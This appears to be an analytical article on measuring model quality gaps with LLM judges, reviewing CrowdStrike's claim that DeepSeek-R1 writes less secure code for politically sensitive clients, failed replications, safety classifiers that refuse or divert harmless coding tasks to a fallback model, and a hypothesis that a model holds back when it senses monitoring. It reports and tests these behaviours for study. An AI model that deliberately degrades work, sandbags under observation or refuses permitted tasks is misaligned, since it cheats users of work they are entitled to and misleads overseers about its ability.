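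An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's answers. It costs little and can apply plain-language criteria to any subject. Its verdicts can change with the wording of its instructions, and it usually grades a program without the results of running it. Still, it isn't necessarily worse than the alternatives. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026), a small model trained as a judge beat two static analysers by a wide margin on 142 Python programs that people had labelled. Outside auditors who need thousands of grades will often have no other affordable option, so they need to know how a judge's mistakes affect a comparison.

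### How grading errors change a gap

Suppose the tester wants to know what share of programs contain a serious security flaw. The judge's sensitivity is the share of flawed programs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound programs that it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how the two distort a score. Applied to flaws, their formula is

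measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

When sensitivity and specificity are both 91%, a true rate of flawed programs of 19% is measured as 24.6%, because the judge wrongly flags 9% of the many sound programs. A true rate of 29% is measured as 32.8%, so a 10-point gap shrinks to 8.2 points. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.82 here and would be zero for a judge that guesses at random.

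If the judge makes the same errors in both conditions, it can hide a quality gap but can't create one. The danger is that its errors differ between the conditions, which can produce a false gap.

| | True rate, condition A | True rate, condition B | Judge's specificity, A and B | Measured rates | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real gap, same judge errors | 19% | 29% | 91%, 91% | 24.6%, 32.8% | 8.2 |
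| No gap, judge harsher on B | 19% | 19% | 91%, 81% | 24.6%, 32.7% | 8.1 |
| Real gap, judge more lenient on B | 19% | 29% | 91%, 99% | 24.6%, 27.1% | 2.5 |

Nobody could tell the first row from the second using the measured rates alone. Grading more answers wouldn't help, because the judge would apply the same bias to each one.

When the tester knows the judge's error rates, the formula can run backwards:

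true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

To estimate the judge's error rates, people have to grade a sample of the answers it grades. Lee and colleagues calculate that for a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and a measured rate of 30%, people have to grade about 200 answers to get a 95% confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points, however many the judge grades.

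Estimating the judge's error rates once and applying them to both conditions can make the comparison less accurate than the raw grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, on which Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones but did better with Qwen's, and its raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

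Fiedler correctly found that Gemma was better with a method that uses a separate human-graded sample for each model. The method takes the average human grade in the sample, then adds the judge's average on all the answers minus its average on the sample. But because the judge was so poor, the method put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, three times the true gap.

To compare prompts this way, a tester draws a random sample from each condition and has people grade both. The samples have to be fairly large. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop in specificity from 91% to 81%, the tester would need about 185 sound programs in each condition.

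### Keeping the grader blind

The easiest protection is to hide from the grader which condition an answer came from. Many cues unrelated to quality can sway a judge. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect programs in five programming languages and asked six language models to grade them. The researchers then changed the comments or variable names, or added unused functions, without changing what the programs did.

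A comment such as "I'm new to coding" made the judges harsher. With the comment, GPT-4o, for instance, accepted 79.6% of the correct Python programs, down from 84.7%, and rejected 71.0% of the incorrect ones, up from 63.1%. On a set that was half correct and half incorrect, the measured success rate would fall from 60.8% to 54.3% even though the code was the same. A comment that misdescribed the task had a much larger effect, reducing GPT-4o's acceptance rate for correct programs to 60.5%.

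These judges are old, and newer ones may be less susceptible, but researchers have found similar effects outside code. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) found that LLM graders largely agreed when they were not told a text's source, but gave lower scores when the text was attributed to Chinese authors. The effect was strongest in DeepSeek's own reasoning model. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), labels for an author's education shifted verdicts while gender labels had almost no effect, so a tester can't assume that every label matters or that none does.

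A judge's explanations don't reliably show what influenced its grades. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges preferred answers labeled as written in 2025 over answers labeled as written in 1950, but their written justifications never mentioned the labels.

Hiding the prompt from the judge isn't enough, because the answer itself can reveal the condition. If the prompt mentions a pretraining project, the model may put "pretraining" in a comment or a file name. For code, the tester can strip all comments and rename variables by the same rule in both conditions before grading. Prose is harder to clean. A reviewer can check the cleaned answers by guessing which condition each came from, and if the guesses are better than chance, the grading isn't blind.

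The tester can also measure the judge's bias directly by inserting the suspect label into answers from the neutral condition and having the judge grade them again. This placebo edit, made to the answer instead of the prompt, leaves the quality unchanged, so any systematic change in the grades comes from the judge.

### CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, whose weights anyone can download. In November the security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that the model writes less secure code when the prompt mentions subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. This is probably the best-known claim that a model's quality depends on an irrelevant detail in the prompt.

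CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in 10 security categories, such as cryptography and database access. The system prompt began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code" and continued with a modifier, for example "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". There were 121 versions of the system prompt, including one without a modifier. CrowdStrike sent each task five times under each version, for 250 answers per version and 30,250 in all. It ran the downloadable weights, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the answers.

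An LLM judge scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). Without a modifier, 19% of the answers were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike also reports that mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, led to significantly less secure code.

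To check the judge, a CrowdStrike analyst scored 85 randomly chosen answers by the same criteria. The judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.89. (F1 combines the share of flagged programs that are vulnerable with the share of vulnerable programs that the judge flags.) CrowdStrike does not report sensitivity or specificity, but these two figures put bounds on both. An accuracy of 91% on 85 answers means 8 errors, and with 8 errors, an F1 of 0.89 means the judge correctly flagged between 31 and 34 programs. Depending on how many of the errors were false alarms and how many were missed vulnerabilities, sensitivity was between 79% and 100% and specificity between 84% and 100%.

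Those numbers also imply that the analyst considered at least 31 of the 85 answers vulnerable, or 36%, about twice the 19% baseline. Perhaps the sample included answers from weaker models, or CrowdStrike calculated F1 in a less common way. Either way, the judge's error rates on that sample may not hold for the answers in the main comparison.

If sensitivity and specificity were both 91% in every configuration, the true rates would be about 12% and 22%, and the real gap would be 10 points instead of 8.2. Uniform errors would therefore make the measured gap too small. But the errors might not be uniform if the judge knew which modifiers were used, and CrowdStrike does not state whether the judge saw them or whether anyone removed references to them from the code. The code probably contained such references. In a follow-up test with a more elaborate prompt, DeepSeek-R1 built a web app called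 "Uyghurs Unchained", a title that would have revealed the subject of the prompt to any grader who saw it.

If the true rate is 12%, a fall in the judge's specificity from 91% to 82% on the Tibet prompts would produce the whole 8.2-point gap. That would be a large bias, though not much larger than the one a beginner's comment caused in GPT-4o. The check on the judge can't rule it out, because it covered 85 graded answers spread over 121 configurations. But there is no evidence that it happened, and an unblinded judge could as easily have been more lenient.

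### The statistics of the Tibet result

CrowdStrike describes several of its results as statistically significant but publishes no tests or p-values. With 250 answers in each condition, a rough calculation puts the standard error of the gap between 19% and 27.2% at about 3.8 points if the answers are independent. That gives a z-score (the gap divided by its standard error) of about 2.2 and a p-value of 0.03.

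A p-value of 0.03 would be significant for a single planned comparison. But CrowdStrike compared 120 modified prompts with the baseline, and 0.03 is far above Holm's limit for the smallest of 120 p-values, which is about 0.0004. Under Benjamini–Hochberg with a 10% false discovery rate, it would be significant only if at least 36 of the 120 comparisons had p-values of 0.03 or less. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike might have selected especially striking results, since it gave a figure for Tibet only in combination with an industrial control system.

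The rough calculation could be too pessimistic because it ignores that every configuration used the same 50 tasks. If differences in task difficulty account for half of the variation in the results, comparing each task with itself would raise z to about 3.1. If they account for 70%, z would be about 4.0, enough to remain significant after the correction. But if the modifier's true effect varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 15 points, the 3.1 would fall to 2.4. CrowdStrike did not publish the task-by-task results that would settle this.

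Pooling answers across configurations could help more. CrowdStrike's list contains 13 named organisations, 11 general contexts such as "for a financial institution", and 8 geopolitical modifiers. Pairing each general context (or none) with each geopolitical modifier (or none) gives 108 configurations, and adding the named organisations on their own gives exactly 121, so this is probably the design. Tibet would then appear in 12 configurations, giving 3,000 answers to compare with the 3,000 that had the same contexts and no geopolitical modifier. Even a 3-point gap might be detectable, and there would be only 8 comparisons to correct for. The standard errors would still have to account for there being only 50 tasks. CrowdStrike may have based its claims about Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong on a pooled analysis like this, but it published no pooled rates.

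### The missing comparison

The Tibet prompt adds both a place and an industrial control system to the baseline. A fairer baseline would mention an industrial control system but no place. CrowdStrike's report doesn't give the figure for that prompt, but Tom's Hardware had reported it as 22.8% two months earlier in *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, which was based on a Washington Post article about CrowdStrike's tests.

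The 22.8% figure is 57 answers out of 250 and 27.2% is 68 out of 250, so the two very likely come from the same study. Tibet then accounts for 4.4 points of the 8.2-point rise, and z falls to about 1.1. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The other 3.8 points came with a phrase that has no political content, although chance could explain that difference too.

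Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, found that changing a single character in a prompt can be enough to turn secure code into vulnerable code. A model without bias could therefore still respond to CrowdStrike's modifiers, although CrowdStrike argued that they should have no effect on such a model because they were irrelevant to the tasks. These changes may cancel out over many tasks, but only a placebo modifier can show whether they do. "Based in the USA", which CrowdStrike also tested, would have been a reasonable placebo for Tibet, but the report doesn't give the vulnerability rate for it. The report also gives no rates for Western models with the same modifiers, which would show whether those models also write worse code when the prompt mentions Tibet.

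The strongest result in the press reports is that 42.1% of DeepSeek's answers were unsafe when the industrial control system was for the Islamic State, compared with 22.8% when the request didn't mention the group. The Washington Post, as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, also reports that DeepSeek refused 61% of requests for the Islamic State. If that rate held for this request, at most 39% of all replies could have contained flawed code, so the 42.1% must exclude refusals. That leaves roughly 98 answers, and the difference still has a z-score of about 3.6, just enough to remain significant after correcting for 120 comparisons.

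This result has two weaknesses. Leaving out the refusals may have distorted the rate. And a model might write worse code for the Islamic State even if it had no political training, since the group is widely regarded as a terrorist organisation. The Washington Post reported that Western models also won't help with the group's projects.

### Two failed replications

Researchers at MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, tried to reproduce the effect in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*. They first copied CrowdStrike's approach with two of its prominent triggers and a control, using 20 tasks with five answers each and an LLM judge that scored from 1 to 5. They saw no noticeable difference. They then replaced the judge's scale with a yes-or-no question for each task, such as whether the code was open to SQL injection (an attack that slips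 commands into a database query), and again saw no difference.

To avoid depending on a judge, they tested the triggers on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a security benchmark developed by Meta and CrowdStrike that includes a static analyser for generated code. They again found no difference. The triggers also did not hurt DeepSeek-R1's ability to solve ordinary programming problems, even when the researchers made the prompt much more hostile to the Chinese Communist Party. The model began to refuse only when they described the company as affiliated with "a Falun Gong terrorist group".

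The first two experiments were too small to provide much evidence. With 100 answers per condition, a rise from 19% to 27.2% would reach significance only about 28% of the time. An 80% chance would take about 410 answers per condition. Even CrowdStrike's 250 gave only about a 59% chance of detecting the effect it reported. A test with 28% power finds no significant difference 72% of the time if the effect is real and 95% of the time if it isn't, so one such result lowers the odds that the effect is real by only about a quarter.

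The high baseline in the MATS experiment with the 1-to-5 scale also made any effect of a trigger harder to detect. Without a trigger, the judge gave about 85% of the code a score of 3 or more, which the researchers counted as vulnerable. CrowdStrike does not give its threshold, so its 19% baseline may not measure the same thing. If 85% of the code really was vulnerable, a trigger had little room to make it worse. The same increase in log-odds as CrowdStrike's rise from 19% to 27.2% would raise 85% to only about 90%, and an experiment with 100 answers per condition would detect that about 19% of the time. If the judge was instead flagging sound code, its false positives would have shrunk any real gap between conditions.

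One reader of the post suspected a grading fault, but concluded after reading the answers that DeepSeek-R1 really was writing insecure code. The tasks may explain part of this, since the same reader thought each was meant to have both a secure and an insecure solution. Baselines like this aren't unusual. In *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (2026), all eight models tested wrote vulnerable code more than 56% of the time.

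The static analysis experiment had more answers and no judge that could be biased. With 282 answers per condition, it would have detected CrowdStrike's gap about 64% of the time if the analyser had caught every flaw. If the analyser had caught only half of them, the chance would have been about 33%. The MATS researchers warn that they lack a background in security, that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design, and that their approach may be why they found nothing.

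The researchers who compared medical advice for malicious and ordinary users also tried to reproduce CrowdStrike's result, independently of MATS, and could not. They report this in a single sentence and give no sample sizes or grading method, so readers cannot calculate how likely the attempt was to succeed.

The refusals are the best-supported finding. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of coding requests on behalf of Falun Gong, while Western models almost always wrote the code, and grading error is unlikely to explain a difference that large. CrowdStrike also saw the model plan a full answer in its reasoning and then decline at the last moment. But users can see a refusal, whereas the claim that drew attention was about code that looks normal but is less safe.

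That claim remains unproven for Tibet. When both prompts include the industrial control system, the published gap is mostly within the range of chance, and the judge may not have been blind. The replications were too weak to refute the claim. Anyone can run the model, so a larger test is feasible. It would compare "an industrial control system based in Tibet" with the same system in several places that are not politically sensitive, using a judge that sees only code stripped of comments and names. Without pairing, detecting a rise from 22.8% to 27.2% would take about 1,500 answers per condition, such as five answers to each of 300 tasks. Fewer would be needed if the results for each task are similar across conditions.

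## Comparing task types on a live service

When the subject of a request may trigger a safeguard, a tester often can't use the same task in both conditions and has to compare different tasks. Testers could see how well this works with Claude Fable 5 because its refusals and its fallbacks to Claude Opus 4.8 were visible. They knew that a task effect existed and could find out which tasks it affected.

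### How evaluators scored diverted tasks

Evaluators disagreed about how to handle diverted tasks, which Opus 4.8 answered in whole or in part. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm that helped Anthropic evaluate Fable 5 before release, switched the fallback on and counted the resulting answers as Fable 5's. The safeguards diverted about 8% of the tasks in the firm's Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. Fable 5 still came first with 64.9, about five points ahead of GPT-5.5, the highest-scoring model from another company.

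Blending probably lowered Fable 5's score only slightly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The model scored 53%, more than 7 points above Opus 4.8, with 9% of the questions diverted to the fallback model. If its lead on those questions would have matched its lead on the rest, diverting them lowered its score by about 0.7 points.

The launch results in Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) also include Opus 4.8's answers. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the company published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. Fable 5's score on the company's overall index was nearly the same in both sets (75.14% and 74.92%). On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and it dropped from second place to 94th.

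A tester can use the two GPQA scores together to estimate how often Fable 5 refused and how accurate it was when it answered. The 37.6-point difference comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right, so Fable 5 refused at least 37.6% of the questions. It answered 55.56% correctly, so it refused at most 44.4%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore between 89% and 100%, and the 55.56% score is no sign that the model is bad at science.

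The coding benchmark BridgeBench also scored fallbacks as zero. Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, instead left refused tasks out. On the 917 scenarios that both models completed, Fable 5 scored 92.9 and Opus 4.8 scored 92.0. Fable 5 had refused another 26 that Opus 4.8 finished. If those 26 counted as zero, Fable 5 would score 90.3 and fall behind Opus 4.8, unless Opus 4.8 averaged below about 32 on them.

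The blended score reflects what users get in Anthropic's apps, and counting refusals as failures reflects what they get from the API with the fallback off. Leaving refusals out comes closest to measuring Fable 5's own ability, but only on the tasks its classifiers allowed. None of these rules measures how well Fable 5 would have done on the diverted tasks.

Comparing whole benchmarks doesn't show it either, because Fable 5's advantage varied so much between them. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests freelance projects, it completed 16.1% to a professional standard, about twice Opus 4.8's rate, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. On Tessl's scenarios the two models nearly tied. Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, gave the model 200 vulnerability-fixing tasks for the security company Endor Labs. It scored 59.8% on making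 the code work and 19.0% on making it secure, which Compagna called average. Since the model led most coding benchmarks, a cybersecurity classifier might explain its average security result, but this might also be one more benchmark on which its lead was small.

### Why diverted tasks need a reference model

Another approach is to compare a benchmark's diverted tasks with the rest. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the counts needed for the version released on 1 September, with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, the service used a fallback on 23 of 267 tasks. The score was 85.02% with those tasks counted as usual and 79.03% with them counted as failures, which works out to 227 and 211 successes. The service therefore solved 16 of the 23 diverted tasks (70%) and 211 of the other 244 (86%). On SRE Bench, where the safeguards had the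 largest effect, it solved 32 of 195 diverted tasks (16%) and 28 of the other 67 (42%).

Tasks that resemble hacking may be harder for every model, so neither gap measures how much the safeguards reduce quality. To separate task difficulty from the effect of the weaker fallback model, the tester again needs a reference model.

Anthropic could use Mythos, the ideal reference, but outside evaluators couldn't. Digital Applied (2026), citing the system card, reports that safety refusals interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench trials, and that Anthropic attributes Fable 5's small deficits against Mythos 5 to the fallback. For version 5.1, Anthropic published both models' scores in one table. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that cybersecurity safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's Terminal-Bench score by 5.1 points, on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

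That loss is an average over all tasks, most of which the safeguards didn't interrupt. If they still interrupted about 20.9% of trials, the loss on an interrupted trial was about 24 points. The overall loss in Vals AI's run can't have been as large, because even if Fable 5.1 would have solved all 23 diverted tasks by itself, it would have gained only 7 successes, or 2.6 points. The safeguards probably diverted more tasks in Anthropic's run, though chance could explain part of the difference.

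It is also hard to say which tasks count as diverted. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, found that on most of its benchmarks the majority of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had started its analysis. In the median case, the model had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens, so a diverted answer can be partly Fable's work. The same task may also be diverted on one attempt and not on the next. For example, Fable might open a sensitive file and trigger the classifier the first time, then take another route and finish the task the second time. If the tester sorts attempts by whether the fallback model took over, the groups may differ in how Fable approached the problem as well as in which model answered. Sorting tasks by subject before the test avoids this.

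### The refusals on Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides results that allow a comparison with reference models. In its benchmark, models use a virtual computer to carry out long professional tasks, such as laying out a circuit board or parsing a company's financial filing. Fable 5 passed 22.0% of the tasks overall, GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. Fable 5 passed 34.3% of the tasks in the easiest of three tiers and none in the hardest.

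*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% on those that switched. These figures seem to contradict the 22.0% overall rate, because switching on 35% of tasks would give a combined rate of 21.0%. A rate of 22.0% would mean that only about 15% of tasks switched.

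Converting the percentages back into numbers of tasks resolves most of the mismatch. The public set has 152 tasks. The article gives GPT-5.5's rate as 23.8% rather than its overall 24.0%, presumably because the 23.8% covers only the tasks that Fable 5 did alone. There must have been 101 of these, the only number up to 152 that gives both 22.8% and 23.8% with whole numbers of passes (23 for Fable 5 and 24 for GPT-5.5). That leaves 51 diverted tasks, or 34% of the set, close to the reported 35%. Nine passes out of those 51 is 17.6%.

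In total, Fable 5 then passed 32 of 152 tasks, or 21.1%. The published 22.0% corresponds to 33.5 passes, which is possible only if repeated runs were averaged, as Sun and colleagues did for some of the models. The split most likely comes from one run and the overall rate from an average of several. Mixing the two produced the 15%. Because the two groups' pass rates were only 5 points apart, an extra 1.5 passes cut the implied diverted share by more than half.

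With these counts, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 can serve as reference models. Their figures for the diverted tasks are approximate because each is the model's overall passes minus its passes on the other 101 tasks.

| | 101 tasks Fable 5 did alone | 51 diverted tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 with fallback | 23 (22.8%) | 9 (17.6%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 24 (23.8%) | 12.5 (24.5%) |
| Opus 4.8 | 16 (15.8%) | 8 (15.7%) |

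The diverted tasks were apparently no harder than the others, since neither reference model did noticeably worse on them. Fable 5's service scored 5.1 points lower on the diverted tasks than on the others. The difference in differences is about 6 points against GPT-5.5 and 5 against Opus 4.8. The service's 17.6% on diverted tasks is also close to Opus 4.8's own score, as one would expect if Opus 4.8 did much of the work on those tasks.

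GPT-5.5 is a reasonable reference because Sun and colleagues found that it and Fable 5 had similar strengths across professional fields, with computational mathematics near the top and education at the bottom. But the test is much too small to confirm the effect. The standard error of the 6-point result is about 10 points if the four scores are independent, and perhaps 7 if the models tend to fail the same tasks. If Fable 5 had done the diverted tasks as well as GPT-5.5's results predict, it would have passed 12 instead of 9. A tester who had only the pass rates would have missed a known safeguard that affected a third of the tasks.

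### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the US government forced Anthropic to make Fable 5 unavailable three days after the launch because of a jailbreak. When the model returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier, many users were convinced it had become less capable. paddo writes that the weights were the same and that the classifier was sending hard tasks to Opus 4.8.

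Economists call an event like this a natural experiment, because something outside the researcher's control changes the conditions at a known time. Anyone with scores from before the withdrawal could repeat the test and compare the results. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training and test data for AI developers, had such scores from APEX-SWE, its software engineering benchmark. The benchmark's two categories are Integration, which involves building and connecting systems, and Observability, which involves finding faults from the logs and other data that a running system produces. Mercor published the June scores in *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) and the July scores in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*.

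| | June | July | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observability | 69.67% | 50.33% | 19.33 |
| Integration | 61.33% | 59.33% | 2.00 |
| Difference in differences | | | 17.33 |

This calculation uses the Integration tasks as the baseline instead of a reference model, so the estimate is right only if Observability and Integration would have changed by the same amount without the new classifier. The conclusion is the same in log-odds, where Observability fell by 0.82 and Integration by 0.08.

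All four percentages are multiples of 1/300, so each probably comes from 300 graded answers, perhaps three attempts at each of 100 tasks. If the answers were independent, the difference in differences would have a standard error of 5.6 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 28. But repeated attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together. In June Mercor reported an overall score of 65.5% with a margin of 6.2 points, while 600 independent answers would have given a margin of 3.8. Widening the interval by the same factor, about 1.6, gives a range from −1 to 35, which just includes zero.

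This second interval is too wide if Mercor used the same tasks in both months, because the difficulty of each task then cancels out. If there were 100 tasks in each category and the only changes were tasks that went from solved to failed, the standard error would be about 4 points. If chance also turned another 10% of the tasks in each category from solved to failed and 10% from failed to solved, the standard error would be nearly 8 points, and the interval would run from about 2 to 32. Debugging very probably declined more than integration, but we can't tell from the published scores how much more.

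The new classifier is a plausible cause, and Mercor blames it, saying that it flags more harmless coding and debugging requests and sends them to Opus 4.8. Mercor's *Claude Opus 4.8 tops APEX-SWE, places 2nd on APEX-Agents* reports that Opus 4.8 had scored 43.3% on Observability and 47.3% on Integration. If Opus 4.8 matched those averages on the diverted tasks, then compared with June, the classifier would have had to divert an additional 73% of Observability tasks and 14% of Integration tasks to cause these falls. The Observability share could be as low as 19% if Fable 5 would have solved every diverted task and Opus 4.8 failed them all. Mercor's post doesn't give the number of diverted tasks, so readers can't check whether the real share was in that range.

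### What else changed between June and July

Mercor ran the June test before the launch, and the July test on the model Anthropic had re-released to the public. Between the two tests, Anthropic also made its silent safeguard on AI development visible, though few of Mercor's tasks are likely to have triggered it.

Mercor's setup may have changed too. In June it reported that Fable 5 scored 45.0% on APEX-Agents, a companion benchmark of work in law, banking and consulting, and used 924,000 tokens per run. In July it reported a score of 43.6% and 1.37 million tokens per run for the June model. Both posts list 246 of 480 tasks as solved by that model. Mercor doesn't explain the revision. It may have rerun the model with different settings or calculated the averages differently. The June model's APEX-SWE figures are the same in both posts, so a similar revision there is less likely.

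Part of the fall may be a return to the average. In June, Fable 5 was the only model Mercor had tested that did better on Observability than on Integration, but by July it did better on Integration, like the others. Luck is unlikely to account for most of the 19-point fall, though, because Mercor's margin of error implies a standard error of about 4.5 points for one category's score.

A change that lowered quality across the whole service would cancel out in the difference in differences. There is also little sign of one, since Fable 5's score on APEX-Agents barely moved after the return, from 43.6% to 43.3%. Besides the classifier, the remaining possible explanations are changes that would hurt debugging in particular, such as a new limit on how much log data the model can read. No such change is known, but Mercor's scores alone can't rule one out.

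Mercor also has a commercial interest, since AI developers are its customers and it depends on them for early access to models. The retest made a leading developer's product look worse, which doesn't obviously serve that interest, but a dramatic change in the rankings draws attention to Mercor's benchmark. If Mercor published the result for each task, with the model that answered it, others could check the claim without trusting Mercor.

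### Controls for a service that changes

Natural experiments are rare, and a tester usually learns of a change to a service late or not at all. The best protection is to interleave the conditions. For a difference in differences, the tester can send requests in blocks of four, giving the tested model and the reference model one ordinary task and one suspect task each, in random order, so that each block produces its own estimate. If the provider updates the service on the third day, nearly every block still falls entirely before or after the update, and the tester can see whether the estimates shift. Agentic tasks can take hours (Sun and colleagues stopped each run after five hours), so the four runs in a block should start together.

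Comparing a service on two dates, as in Mercor's retest, requires anchor tasks because interleaving can't help. Anchor tasks are a fixed set sent to the service at regular intervals, ideally including both suspect and ordinary tasks. If the usual pass rate is well established at 70%, about 170 answers a day give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 60% on that day. Fewer answers are enough if the anchors give consistent results.

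For a service with visible fallbacks, the tester can record whether each anchor was diverted, which takes far fewer answers than detecting a drop in quality. Suppose the anchors include 20 harmless prompts close to the edge of a restricted subject, such as debugging a login page, and ten of them switch from undiverted to diverted overnight while none switches the other way. If switches in either direction were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur only about once in 500 times. The tester would therefore know within a day that the classifier had probably changed.

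Anchors work only if the benchmark stays the same. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 an index score of 64.9 at launch, but *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports 60, because the index had since changed. The model's score on Vals AI's own index was 75.15% at launch and is now 66.54%. Its scores on individual tests such as LegalBench and Vibe Code Bench are identical to the launch figures, so the index evidently changed and not the model. Agents' Last Exam replaces some of its public tasks about every six months to keep them from leaking into training data, so pass rates on the current version, which has 122 tasks according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, can't be compared with June's. A tester can keep a private core of tasks that never changes and rotate the rest. Private tasks are harder to use with Fable 5, because Anthropic requires users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days.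 ARC Prize withheld its private tests because of this condition.

Graders can change as well. Sun and colleagues avoid LLM judges wherever possible, partly because a new version of the judge could change the rankings without anyone noticing. They grade about 93% of their task types with fixed code. When an LLM judge is necessary, the tester should save every answer and have one version of the judge grade the old and new answers together, in random order.

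Many providers offer both a general name that always points to the latest model and a specific name for one version. A tester should use the specific name, but it gives limited protection. Fable 5, for example, kept its name when it returned with a new classifier. *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2*, a Japanese post on whether Anthropic had quietly weakened Opus 4.8, cites Anthropic's documentation to explain that a model's identifier fixes its weights and configuration, but the software that serves it and the app's system prompt can change. In Claude Code, the program version, effort setting and fallback rules also matter. The author had the impression that Opus 4.8's answers got worse for short periods from mid-June. This is weak evidence, but if it is right, Fable 5's fallback answers would have got worse at the same times.

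The tester should therefore record these settings with every answer, along with the time, the endpoint and the model that replied. In Claude Code, the fallback to Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log event, so evaluators who saved only the answer text couldn't tell which model had written it. For long tasks, the log should also show the step at which any switch between models happened. As a reference, the tester can run an openly available model on hardware they control, keeping the weights and software the same throughout, so that any change during the test must come from the live service.

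## Finding the cause of a difference

Suppose a tester has shown that a service writes worse code for training language models, even after accounting for the code's difficulty. The model's training data may have contained too little of that kind of code, an engineer may have misconfigured a server, or the provider may be sending those requests to a cheaper model. The bad answers could look the same in every case, so the tester needs tests whose results would differ depending on the cause.

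### Six possible causes

The cause may lie in the model's weights, either because the model is less capable on the subject or because training meant for something else, such as refusing dangerous requests or avoiding political topics, affected its work on the subject. The service around the model may also have a fault, route requests to another model, or make a hidden change, such as adding a prompt or a steering vector. The model may also hold back because of something it infers about its situation, such as who will use the result.

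| Cause | What it predicts | A test that helps to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Less ability, from thin training data | The gap appears on every platform and date, and in the raw weights. Equally unusual subjects that nobody restricts show similar gaps. | Compare the suspect tasks with equally unusual harmless ones |
| Side effect of safety or political training | The gap appears in the raw weights and depends on wording or stated purpose, even when the work is the same | Change only the purpose, then repeat on a version of the model from before that training |
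| Infrastructure fault | The gap starts and stops on particular dates, or differs between platforms | Repeat on another platform and another day |
| Routing to another model | Answers to the suspect prompts resemble those of one specific other model | Compare them statistically with that model's own answers |
| Hidden prompt or steering | The gap disappears in the raw weights, and the answers match no other model | Compare the service with the raw weights, or an app with the API |
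| The model holds back | The gap changes with signs of monitoring, or with what the result is for | Vary those signs while the task stays the same, and read the model's reasoning if possible |

Most of these tests rule out only some causes. Suppose a model gives better answers about a training script when the tester disguises the script's subject. Lack of ability can't explain that, because the disguise makes the task no easier. But the disguise may have got the request past a classifier, or it may have removed words that safety training had taught the model to treat cautiously. Sending both versions to the raw weights, without a classifier, would separate these explanations.

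It makes sense to look for a fault first, because repeating the comparison a week later or on a second platform requires only more answers. Lack of ability is the hardest cause to confirm. If it is the cause, the other tests should find nothing, so a tester identifies it mostly by elimination.

### Testing which model is answering

The simplest test for routing is to ask the model what it is. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried this on several open-weight models. The models could usually name their family and maker, but they reliably answered fewer than 5% of direct questions about their size or numerical precision. A system prompt describing the model as Llama, made by Meta, often made it misidentify itself.

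A better approach is to compare the answers themselves. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) does this with a two-sample test, which checks whether two collections of data could have come from the same source.

1. The tester picks a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles, which the model had to continue.
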